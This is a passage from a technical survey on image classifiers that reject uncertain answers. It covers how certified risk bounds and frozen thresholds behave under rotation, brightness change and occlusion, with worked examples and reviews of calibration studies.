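Gogulapati's study, *ShiftGuard*, shows how much this correction can raise the certified bound. It compared 315 rules (five scores, 21 thresholds for each, and three calibration set sizes), so each bound used $\delta=0.05/315$. At that level, certifying a risk of at most 5% requires at least 171 accepted images, even if none are misclassified. The chosen entropy rule accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images; 15 of those (1.8%) were misclassified, which gave a certified bound of 4.03%. If Gogulapati had fixed this one rule in advance, the same counts would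 have given a bound of about 2.7%.

The rule's 2.05% error rate on the test images was well below the 5% target. With only 250 calibration images, the coverage of the certified entropy rule dropped from 84.82% to 70.84%, and no distance-based rule could be certified to meet the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure tries fewer thresholds. It sorts the calibration images by confidence and searches by repeated halving, so about 5,000 images require at most 13 thresholds, and the program divides $\delta$ by 13. For a target risk of 5%, their CIFAR-10 classifier answered on 95.96% of the test images with an error rate of 4.86%. For a target of 1%, it answered on 78.56% with an error rate of 0.92%. These error rates were much closer to the targets than in *ShiftGuard*, probably in large part because Geifman and El-Yaniv had five times as many calibration images. The procedure works with any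 score, so *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) could apply it to a program that identifies molecules.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses a simpler method that takes the lowest threshold at which the risk is acceptable. The method's guarantee depends on how stable the chosen threshold is when the data change slightly.

### Why the guarantee ends when the images change

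The certified bound applies only to images from the same population as the calibration images. Rotating the images changes which of them the rule accepts and how often the classifier is wrong on the accepted images. Calibrating on more upright photographs would make the estimate of risk on upright photographs more precise, but the risk on rotated ones would still be unknown.

*Certify or Refuse* sets out further assumptions under which a guarantee can carry over to a new population. The chance of error on any given image must stay the same, so that only the frequency of different images changes. No kind of image may become more than a known number $B$ times as common as before. The tester also needs unlabelled images from the new population. Accepted errors can then become at most $B$ times as frequent. In Gogulapati's test they made up 1.74% of all images, so with $B=3$ they could rise to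 about 5.2%.

Software rotation violates the second assumption. It leaves black corners, which hardly ever occur in ordinary calibration images, so no finite $B$ covers the rotated images. A mild brightness change is more likely to satisfy the assumption, because most collections already contain some bright and some dim photographs, but the tester would still have to justify a value for $B$.

Conformal prediction, a related method that outputs a set of possible classes instead of one answer, loses its guarantees in the same way. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) sets its thresholds on clean images, tests them on ImageNet-C, and states that no method keeps its guarantee there. Under brightness change, 84.1% of the sets contained the right class at severity 3, and 74.6% did at severity 5.

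### Running the frozen rule

Once the threshold is set, the tester freezes it along with the classifier and the score. The test images must be separate from the calibration images, and a rotated copy of a calibration image does not count as separate. The tester then does the following:

1. Run the classifier on the unshifted test images, saved in the same format as the shifted copies.
2. Apply one shift at one severity to every image, such as a rotation of 10 degrees.
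3. For each copy, record the answer, whether it is right, the confidence score, and whether the rule accepts it.
4. Repeat for every severity, then for the other two shifts.

Saving the score itself, and not just the decision, allows other researchers to try different thresholds later without running the classifier again.

Results on copies of the same photograph are not independent, because a dog that is hard to recognise at 10 degrees is probably hard to recognise at 12. If a tester shows 1,000 photographs at 31 angles each, the 31,000 results contain much less information than results on 31,000 different photographs would. The tester should therefore treat each photograph and all its copies as one unit when calculating confidence intervals.

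Gogulapati suggests testing *ShiftGuard*'s frozen thresholds on corrupted images as future work.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rule with a frozen threshold sees 1,000 photographs, first upright and then rotated.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 833 | 609 |
| Accepted and wrong | 17 | 91 |
| Rejected, would have been right | 97 | 141 |
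| Rejected, would have been wrong | 53 | 159 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Coverage | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Share of all errors rejected | 75.7% | 63.6% |
| Share of right answers rejected | 10.4% | 18.8% |

Coverage falls by only 15 percentage points, while the risk becomes six and a half times as high. The rule responds to the rotation, rejecting 159 wrong answers instead of 53. But the classifier makes 180 more errors than before, and the rule accepts 74 of these.

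Someone who monitors only coverage would see rejections rise from 150 to 300 per 1,000 images and might conclude that the rule is working despite the rotation. If the calibration counts had matched those in the upright column, a single threshold fixed in advance would have had a certified risk of about 3%. The actual risk on rotated images is more than four times that, even though the calculation was correct.

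Part of the increase would occur even if the confidence score worked as well as before. On upright images, the rule accepts 24.3% of wrong answers and 89.6% of right ones. At the same rates, but with 250 errors instead of 70, it would accept about 61 wrong answers and 672 right ones, for a risk of 8.3%. So a little over half of the rise from 2% to 13% comes from lower accuracy, and the rest comes from the score being worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on rotated images mainly addresses the lower accuracy, while a better score addresses the poorer separation.

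*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* describes a perfect score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With such a score, the rule accepts no wrong answers until coverage exceeds the classifier's accuracy. Coverage is below accuracy in both columns of the example (85% against 93%, and 70% against 75%), so a perfect score would have produced no accepted errors on upright or rotated images.

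### Risk without coverage

Suppose a second rule, with a much higher threshold, accepts only 20 of the 1,000 rotated photographs, and the classifier gets all 20 right. The second rule's selective risk is 0%, compared with 13% for the rule in the table, but it has almost no practical use because it rejects 98% of the images. The result also doesn't establish that the second rule is safer. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for no errors among 20 images is 13.9%, so its true risk could be as high as the other rule's.

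*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes the same point with a simpler formula. For $m$ accepted images and a fixed threshold, the probability that the measured risk differs from the true risk by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. With 100 accepted images, this guarantees only that the measured risk is within about 14 percentage points of the true risk, at 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson bound is tighter, but it also widens quickly when few images are accepted. This often happens at high severities, so a low measured risk at those severities may be mostly due to chance.

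*Predicted Class Correction* includes a case where the average set size is misleading. Under the strongest contrast loss, sets contained only 0.3 classes on average because 75.7% of them were empty, which amounts to rejecting those images. A small average normally indicates precise answers, so the paper also reports the share of empty sets.

Generalized risk can mislead in the same way, because it also falls to zero when a rule rejects everything. In the worked example, it rises from 1.7% to 9.1%. It is the better figure for an operator estimating how many wrong answers to expect from 1,000 incoming images. Selective risk suits a user deciding how much to trust an answer they have just received.

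### Refitting the threshold

A tester could also raise the threshold until the risk on rotated images is back at 2%. Suppose this leaves 300 accepted images, 6 of them wrong. This seems reassuring because the rule still accepts 30% of the images at its original risk.

But the tester needed labelled rotated images to find the new threshold. The refitted result shows how well the score can separate right from wrong answers when someone knows about the rotation and has labels for it, while the frozen result shows what happens to a user whose camera has slipped unnoticed. A paper that reports only the refitted result could make a rule with a 13% risk look like one with a 2% risk.

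Some common summaries implicitly require refitting the threshold. If a tester measures "risk at 70% coverage" by always accepting the 70% most confident shifted images, each severity needs a new threshold. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set the threshold so that the rule rejects at most 5% of the right answers. If a tester applies that limit separately to each set of shifted images, the threshold also changes with the shift.

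Refitting the threshold is the right choice when the shift is known and lasting. If a camera always hangs at an angle, its owner can collect labelled photographs from it, set the threshold on those, and test it on new ones. The guarantee then applies to that camera for as long as it keeps producing the same kind of images.

### The worst case

The tests so far use each transformation separately. In a worst-case test, an image fails if any allowed transformation produces a wrong answer that the rule accepts. For a set $T$ of transformations, the failure rate is

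$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{t\in T}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i))\ne y_i\ \text{ and }\ s(t(x_i))\ge\tau\big]$$

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest with a similar standard. Each entry had to tell birds from bicycles and could abstain on any picture. It lost if an attacker found a "confident mistake", a picture that it labelled as one and all the human judges labelled as the other. An entry could abstain on every attacked picture without losing, so the organisers also required 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures to keep out entries that never answered.

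A test of rejection under rotation needs a similar safeguard. Imagine a photograph that the classifier labels correctly at 30 of 31 angles, and one that the rule rejects at all 31. If the rule accepts a wrong answer at the remaining angle, the first photograph fails and the second one passes, although the classifier is far more useful on the first. It helps to sort the photographs into three groups, here with invented numbers for 1,000 photographs:

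| Result over all 31 angles | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Right and accepted at every angle | 480 |
| Rejected at one or more angles, but no wrong answer accepted | 210 |
| Wrong answer accepted at one or more angles | 310 |

The worst-case failure rate is 31%, and the classifier is reliable at every angle for only 48% of the photographs. Like worst-case accuracy, the failure rate depends on the grid of angles tested, so a report must include the grid.

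The tester is looking for an angle at which the classifier is wrong and the rule accepts its answer. This may not be the angle with the highest loss, because the classifier's confidence there may be low enough for the rule to reject the answer, while at another angle it makes a confident error. With a grid, the tester can check both conditions at every angle. For pixel perturbations, the attack has to fool the classifier and the rejection rule together, since an attack that ignores the rule would make the system look safer than it is. Pang and colleagues ran such joint attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that fooling both took a perturbation about 2.6 times as large as fooling their classifier alone.

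### What a rejection should cost

A rejection may mean that a person has to look at the image, that a patient waits longer, or that a car hands control back to its driver. The simplest way to account for these consequences is to give each accepted error a penalty of 1 and each rejection a fixed penalty $c$. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) does this for two-class problems and requires $c$ to lie between 0 and 1/2. If $c$ is 0, rejecting every image brings no penalty. If $c$ is 1/2 or more, guessing is at least as good as rejecting, because the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time. With ten classes, even the most likely class can be wrong up to 90% of the time, so rejecting can still be better than guessing when $c$ is above 1/2.

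In the worked example, rejection saves money on upright images only if $c$ is below 53/150, or about 0.35, because 53 of the 150 rejected answers would have been wrong. At $c=0.4$, using the rule costs $17+0.4\times150=77$, while answering everything costs 70. On rotated images, 159 of the 300 rejected answers would have been wrong, so the rule saves money if $c$ is below 0.53. The rule is therefore worth more on rotated images, even though the answers it accepts are less reliable.

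Such calculations require knowing $c$. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that it is hard to put a meaningful cost on, for example, disengaging an autopilot, so they let the user set a target risk and then maximise coverage.

Another decision is whether the rule should reject errors or shifted images. Pang and colleagues argue for rejecting errors. Adversarially trained classifiers correctly label more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, so a detector that rejects every attacked image also rejects many correct labels. Likewise, a perfect rotation detector in the worked example would reject all 1,000 rotated photographs, including the 750 that the classifier gets right.

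Pang and colleagues base their score on the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. This would be an excellent score, but computing it requires the label, so they train a small second network to estimate it. The gain over ordinary confidence was slight. For an adversarially trained classifier on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy among the accepted answers rose from 86.52% to 86.91%. Their aim of rejecting errors still seems sound.

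A rule can also reject too many slightly changed images. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, examined an existing rejection method on handwritten digits. The method rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits and did well on a measure that treats rejecting any altered digit as harmless. But for 99.30% of the digits, it rejected some perturbation of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the largest one allowed. They argue that rejecting a barely changed image should be penalized more heavily than rejecting a heavily changed one.

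For a change of size $r$, up to a maximum of $\varepsilon$, they suggest two costs. The step cost is 1 up to a chosen size and 0 beyond it. The ramp cost falls gradually:

$$\ell(r)=\left(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{t}$$

Chen and colleagues applied these costs to pixel perturbations, but $r$ could also be an angle. With a maximum of 30 degrees and $t=1$, rejecting an image costs 0.8 at 6 degrees and 0.2 at 24 degrees. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1. The loss for each photograph is the highest cost over all allowed angles. If the rule rejects a photograph at 12 and 24 degrees and the classifier labels it correctly at all other angles, the loss is 0.6, the cost of rejecting it at 12 degrees. If the classifier instead gives a wrong answer at 27 degrees and the rule accepts it, the loss is 1.

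Since users will disagree about the cost, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. For each limit between zero and the maximum, the tester counts a photograph as a failure if the rule rejects it at or below that limit or accepts a wrong answer anywhere in the full range. Readers can use this curve to calculate the loss for their own cost, provided the cost falls steadily from 1 to 0. For the ramp with $t=1$, the loss is the average height of the curve.

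A rejection penalty that shrinks as the change grows suits occlusion well, because a covered object eventually becomes unrecognisable and rejection is then the best response. It also suits brightness changes once clipping has erased the detail. It suits rotation less well, because people can still recognise an upside-down dog if they have time to look. A user may therefore find a rejection at 180 degrees as annoying as one at 20, so a constant penalty may be fairer for rotation.

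Someone can also cause unnecessary rejections deliberately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high. This is another reason to report how many correct answers a rule rejects, as well as how many wrong ones it accepts.

### Unknown classes need their own test

On photographs of unknown objects, such as teapots shown to an animal classifier, any rule that accepts at least one photograph has a selective risk of 100%. The useful measure is the share of these photographs that the rule accepts, and lower is better.

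If these images are mixed with known objects, the measured risk depends mostly on the proportion of each. Suppose the rule from the worked example accepts 40% of teapots. If the tester adds 100 teapots to the 1,000 upright photographs, the rule accepts 57 wrong answers out of 890, a risk of 6.4%. With 1,000 teapots, it accepts 417 wrong answers out of 1,250, a risk of 33.4%, although the rule behaves identically in both tests. Reporting a 2.0% risk on known objects and a 40% acceptance rate for teapots describes the rule better than either combined figure.

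### What to report

- The score, the frozen threshold, and the number of thresholds tried.
- The number of calibration images accepted, the number of errors among them, and the certified bound with its confidence level.
- The formula for each shift, the size of each severity step, and whether the training images included similar changes.
- The four counts from the worked example (accepted or rejected, right or wrong) for the unshifted images and for every severity.
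- Coverage and selective risk side by side, with confidence intervals that treat all copies of a photograph as one unit.
- The worst-case failure rate, the full set of transformations behind it, and the share of images that the classifier gets right and the rule accepts throughout.
- Any results with a refitted threshold, under a separate heading.
- The acceptance rate for unknown classes.

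## What happens to confidence under the three shifts

A rejection threshold chosen on ordinary photographs protects a user from errors on rotated, dark or covered ones only if the classifier's average confidence falls as its accuracy falls (calibration) and its wrong answers still get lower confidence than its right ones (ranking).

### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

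Suppose three classifiers each label the same 100 shifted photographs and get 60 right. A frozen rule accepts every answer with confidence of at least 0.8.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of each right answer | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Confidence of each wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Average confidence | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Right answers accepted | 0 | 60 | 60 |
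| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence is always 0.60 and 60% of its answers are right. But its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the rule rejects them all because 0.60 is below the threshold of 0.8. Classifier B gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, yet the rule accepts all 40 of its errors. A threshold of 0.97 would reject them, but the tester would need labelled shifted images to find it. The threshold of 0.8 works only for C, whose confidence is about right on average and also separates right answers from wrong ones.

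The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between each group's accuracy and its average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_g$ in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_g-\mathrm{conf}_g\right|$$

For C, 60 answers have a gap of 0.10 and 40 have a gap of 0.15, which gives an ECE of 0.12. The ECE has no sign, so testers should also report average confidence minus accuracy if they want to know whether confidence is too high or too low.

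Good calibration on the shifted images would limit the error rate among accepted answers, known as the selective risk. If answers with a confidence of $p$ are right with frequency $p$, then answers accepted at 0.8 or above are right at least 80% of the time. This limit is loose, because a rule with a selective risk of 2% on ordinary images could approach 20% on shifted ones without any loss of calibration, if most of the accepted answers had a confidence just above the threshold. The number of right answers the rule can keep at a given risk depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

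### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven ways of computing class probabilities under increasing shift. The simplest was an ordinary network's softmax output, and the second was the same output after temperature scaling on unshifted images. The third was Monte Carlo dropout. The fourth was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starts. The fifth, stochastic variational inference (SVI), learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over many random draws from those ranges. The last two apply dropout or SVI only to the end of the network, which takes less computation.

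In the first experiment, LeNet was trained on MNIST and tested on digits that were rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all seven methods, but their Brier scores differed much more. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). In the toy example of the rotated dog, wrongly answering "cat" with a probability of 0.90 gives a score of about 1.67, roughly twice the penalty of about 0.77 for answering "cat" with 0.51.

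SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. Its confidence was lower overall, and its confident answers were right more often than those of the other methods. Temperature scaling calibrated the network well on ordinary digits, but under shift its Brier score was worse than that of nearly every other method except the plain softmax output.

For photographs, Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them under 16 corruptions at five severities each. At mild severities, all methods had similarly low calibration errors. As the severity rose, calibration worsened for every method, but least for the ensembles, which were also the most accurate. Temperature scaling was better calibrated than the plain softmax output, and dropout and ensembles tended to be better still. The two versions that needed less computation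 did worse than the plain output.

These results are good evidence that calibration on ordinary images does not carry over to shifted ones, but weaker evidence about which method to choose for any of the three shifts. The main results for photographs pool all 16 corruptions, so they don't isolate brightness change, and the test of rotation used only digits. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the methods' ranking on MNIST doesn't reflect their ranking elsewhere. SVI, the best method on rotated digits, was hard to get working on ImageNet.

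### Why temperature scaling barely affects a rejection rule

Temperature scaling uses one constant $T$, fitted on unshifted images, where the classifier makes few errors. It does not increase $T$ when a shift makes errors more common.

Even a better constant would hardly change which images a rule accepts. With two classes, let $d$ be the difference between the higher logit and the lower one. The confidence is

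$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

which increases with $d$ whatever the value of $T$, so the order of the scores stays the same. If a tester chooses the threshold after scaling, the number will be different, but the rule will accept the same ordinary images and the same shifted images as before. With more than two classes the order can change, though usually only a little.

### When a larger angle is easier

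Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, reused the predictions from these experiments to study prediction sets. For each image, they added classes to the set from most to least probable until the probabilities totalled at least 95%. They then measured how often the set contained the true class, which they call "coverage". This differs from the share of images that a classifier answers.

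A prediction set can contain the true class even when the classifier's answer is wrong. If a rotated image of a dog gets probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for horse, the classifier answers "cat" and a threshold of 0.8 accepts that answer. The 95% set contains cat and dog, so the set counts as a success because it includes the true class.

The table shows their averages for ordinary digits and for digits rotated by 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15.

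| Method | Ordinary: set contains the digit | Ordinary: digits per set | Rotated: set contains the digit | Rotated: digits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax output | 99.7% | 1.03 | 47.2% | 1.75 |
| Ensemble | 99.8% | 1.04 | 51.6% | 2.09 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.9% | 1.06 | 52.4% | 2.27 |
| Dropout | 99.9% | 1.06 | 55.2% | 2.33 |
| SVI | 100.0% | 1.55 | 71.5% | 4.85 |

The sets grew under rotation, so the networks' uncertainty increased, but not nearly enough. The plain network's sets were supposed to contain the right digit 95% of the time but did so less than half the time. SVI did better partly because its sets were so large, since even five digits picked at random would contain the right one half the time.

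At 15 degrees, the sets for all methods still contained the right digit at least 95% of the time. This share fell as the angle grew, but beyond about 120 degrees it rose again and the sets became smaller. Kompa and colleagues attribute the recovery to symmetry, since a 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down.

The recovery doesn't extend to every digit. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a network may well become more confident in a wrong answer as the angle approaches 180 degrees. An average over all digits mixes these cases with the zeros and eights. Reporting results for each class would help, as would leaving out digits whose correct label is unclear after rotation.

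The sideways shifts show the same pattern for a different reason. Pixels that leave one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge. On digits 28 pixels wide, the effect was strongest at a shift of 14 pixels, where the edge cuts the digit in half. Shifting further brings the halves back together. On CIFAR-10, the sets were largest at a shift of 16 pixels, half the width of the image.

A higher setting can therefore be an easier test. For occlusion, a larger mask that contains a smaller one can't reveal more of the object, but it can cover a misleading object in the background. If the tester also moves the mask at each severity, a large mask over a dog's back may do less harm than a small one over its face. For rotation, reporting only the result at the highest angle, or only the average over all angles, can hide the range in which the rule fails.

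### Lower confidence after adversarial training

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers, most of them for CIFAR, with standard classifiers of the same design. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence of the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 4, the adversarially trained classifiers were generally much less overconfident than the standard ones. Adversarial training may not explain all of this difference, since some of these classifiers also had extra training data that their standard counterparts lacked.

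The researchers drew ROC curves to see whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These curves plot the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The adversarially trained classifiers did somewhat better when averaged over corruptions, but worse under brightness change, contrast loss, fog and saturation changes.

On brightened images, adversarial training lowered the confidence of wrong answers, but it also made confidence less useful for telling which answers were wrong. Grabinski and colleagues describe the second effect as worse calibration, but their ROC curves measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Squaring every confidence score would change the calibration and leave the curve unchanged. Rejection depends on that ranking, so their result is more relevant to it than their wording suggests.

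Suppose a standard classifier's confidence on brightened images is about 0.95 when it is right and 0.80 when it is wrong. An adversarially trained classifier's confidence might range from 0.50 to 0.80 when it is right and from 0.45 to 0.75 when it is wrong. The second classifier is less overconfident because its confidence in wrong answers is much lower, but no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones well.

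A drop in confidence improves rejection under shift only if it is larger on shifted images than on ordinary ones, or larger for wrong answers than for right ones. If every score fell by 0.2, on both ordinary and shifted images, the tester would choose a threshold 0.2 lower and accept exactly the same images.

Adversarially trained classifiers are probably only slightly better on average than standard ones at identifying their own errors under corruption. Grabinski and colleagues conclude in one passage that the adversarially trained classifiers are better, and in another that both kinds are equally good. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a standard wide ResNet had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.897 and 0.885 for two adversarially trained networks of the same design. Adversarial training helped most clearly under projected gradient descent attacks, where standard classifiers were often more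 confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

The reported calibration errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images average 0.67 for the standard classifiers and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its confidence is too high throughout, its ordinary ECE can't exceed 0.10. The reported figures apparently come from a different version of the measure and so aren't comparable with ECE values from other studies.

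### Satellite images in 2026

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of confidence under shift, using satellite and aerial photographs. It covers 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from general photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a simple final layer on top to classify scenes, and then added artificial clouds with shadows, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. They counted clouds as occlusion and didn't test rotation.

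Without any shift, the 16 classifiers averaged 84% accuracy. Under clouds, accuracy fell to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. Confidence fell much less. At severity 3, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the general ones, and the error was nearly always overconfidence. These figures imply an average confidence of up to roughly two thirds, about twice the accuracy.

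To test rejection, Lehmann and colleagues discarded the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The gain shrank towards zero as severity rose. It became slightly negative for four encoders, one under clouds and three under sensor noise, meaning the rejected answers were right more often than the accepted ones.

Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a less accurate classifier can gain less by rejecting a tenth of its answers. At an accuracy $a$, the best outcome is that every rejected answer is wrong, which raises accuracy to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. Lehmann and colleagues also report the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the area minus that of a perfect confidence score. For an uninformative score, this excess is $-a\ln a$. The table compares the measured averages with these limits.

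| Clouds | Accuracy | Largest possible gain | Excess area, measured | Excess area, random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.367 |
| Severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.285 |

The measured excess grows from about a quarter of the random value to half and then to 70%. This comparison is rough because it uses averages over 16 encoders and four data sets. But ranking became much worse under clouds, although on average confidence still gave some information about which answers were right. A gain near zero at severity 5 is partly due to how few right answers remained.

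Always rejecting 10% is also a poor response to thick cloud. At severity 5, clouds cover the entire image, so a sensible rule would reject nearly everything. A frozen threshold could do that if confidence fell far enough. Because these classifiers were so overconfident, a frozen threshold would probably have accepted many wrong answers, but the study doesn't report how many.

The encoders trained on satellite images had a higher calibration error than the general ones under every shift at every severity, although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clear images. This is possibly because their features changed less when the image changed, and a final layer that receives nearly the same features will produce nearly the same confidence. Among satellite encoders, 14% of answers were wrong with confidence above 0.9 despite an above-average change in features, compared with 6% among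 general ones. The evidence is only correlational, and the satellite encoder Panopticon had stable features but was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in size and design.

A test on ordinary images is a poor way to choose a classifier with reliable confidence. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by calibration, first on clear images and then under clouds at severity 3. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07 (Kendall's tau), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Swin-Tiny, trained on general photographs, was the best calibrated under clouds at this severity but only average under motion blur.

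### How close these tests come to a frozen rule

Ovadia and colleagues come closest to directly testing rejection under rotation. They plotted accuracy on shifted digits for answers above each of a range of confidence thresholds. The cloud test comes closest for occlusion, although clouds have soft edges and may be partly transparent, unlike a lamp post. Neither study chose a threshold by counting errors on ordinary images and then kept it fixed on shifted ones, so neither measures how far a certified risk of, say, 5% would rise.

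Two other recent studies don't fill this gap. *Predicted Class Correction* kept its thresholds fixed under brightness change, but those thresholds were for prediction sets. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested rotation only on a toy data set. An engineer who needs to know a frozen rule's risk on tilted or partly covered photographs can't derive it from these studies and will have to measure it.

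### Ensembles

An ensemble lowers confidence when its members disagree. Suppose three of five networks answer "cat" with a probability of 0.95, while the other two answer "dog" and give "cat" only 0.03. The average probability for "cat" is 0.58, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects the answer, although it would have accepted each network's individual answer. The method fails when all members make the same mistake, as they might if they all classify a rotated 6 as a 9.

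Ovadia and colleagues checked whether an ensemble does better only because it is larger. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong shift. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies because Ovadia and colleagues didn't fit the ensembles to the test corruptions, but it concerns corruptions in general. On rotated digits, the ensemble's prediction sets contained the right digit only 4 percentage points more often than the plain network's.

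Lehmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit from ensembles. Under moderate cloud, averaging reduced the calibration error somewhat, but a large error remained. For one encoder, Prithvi, it reduced the error by 0.026 at severity 3 and increased it by 0.027 at severity 5. The five ensemble members shared one fixed encoder and differed only in the final layer, so if the encoder gives a cloudy forest the features of a lake, all five final layers receive the same misleading input. Training five complete networks takes more compute but gives their predictions more room to differ.

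A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty comes from a range of functions that fit the training data. Using one as the final layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled the calibration error on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. This is a poor trade-off if most images arrive without a shift.

### Calibrating on artificially damaged images

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, chose the temperature based on the incoming images. They pixelated copies of their labelled calibration images at five strengths, then fitted a separate temperature to the originals and to each pixelated set. For a new batch of unlabelled images, they computed the classifier's average confidence, found the calibration set with the closest average, and used that set's temperature. A hundred new images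 were enough to estimate the average.

This method raises the temperature when a batch looks difficult, so unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it can change what a frozen threshold accepts. In the toy example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence of the wrong answer "cat" from 0.90 to 0.68, so a threshold of 0.8 now rejects it. But if the classifier correctly labels another dog in the same batch with a confidence of 0.94, the same temperature lowers that to 0.74, and the rule rejects it too. The method makes the rule stricter for the whole batch but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

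On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the method had a lower average calibration error than the earlier methods at every severity. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings, it reduced the calibration error to 10.7%, compared with 22.3% without scaling and 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling. On Office-Home, where classifiers move between styles such as clip art and product photographs, the average error was slightly higher with the method (14.3%) than without any scaling (14.0%).

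The researchers calibrated on pixelated images, so they removed pixelation from the test. They also removed brightness, contrast and saturation, because the networks had seen such changes during training. That was fair, but it means the results provide no evidence about brightness change. The corruptions don't include rotation or occlusion either. A tester could calibrate on rotated images instead of pixelated ones, but a good result on rotated test images would then partly reflect that calibration.

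The method also relies on average confidence falling as images become harder, which may not hold for the satellite encoders with stable features. If clouds barely lower their confidence, the method will match a cloudy batch to a mildly damaged calibration set and apply too low a temperature. The images in a batch must also share roughly the same shift, as they do when a camera has slipped. A website that receives one tilted photograph among a thousand upright ones doesn't meet this requirement.

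### Agreement between altered copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, based confidence on how stable a classifier's output is when the picture changes slightly. If the classifier has recognised the object, its output should stay much the same. They made five altered copies of each picture: mirrored, slightly blurred, greyscale, higher-contrast and gamma-corrected.

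One way to measure the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and those for the altered copy, $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. If a greyscale copy changes the probabilities for dog, cat and horse from 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03 to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.18, the divergence is about 0.35. To combine all the copies, Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a small second network on labelled validation images to predict whether the original answer was wrong. Its inputs were the highest logits from the original image and the same classes' logits from each copy.

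In one of their examples, a right and a wrong answer both had a confidence close to 1, but only the wrong one changed much between copies. No threshold on the maximum probability could have separated these two images. They reported the best error detection at the time on three collections of photographs, including ImageNet. The errors came from ordinary test images, so the results don't establish that the method works under shift.

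A score that compares the classifier's answers on altered copies of a picture could fail on strongly rotated objects. A mirrored or greyscale copy of an upside-down dog is still upside down, and the classifier may give the same wrong answer to all the copies. Copies rotated by a few more degrees could be more informative. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that cause errors lie in scattered bands, so a small turn might move the picture out of such a band and change the answer. However, a score that uses rotated copies is designed for rotation, and a good result there would be little evidence of how it performs under occlusion. The existing method has a similar advantage under brightness change because it uses gamma correction. It is also slower, since the classifier has to process six pictures instead of one.

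### Scores built for shifted images

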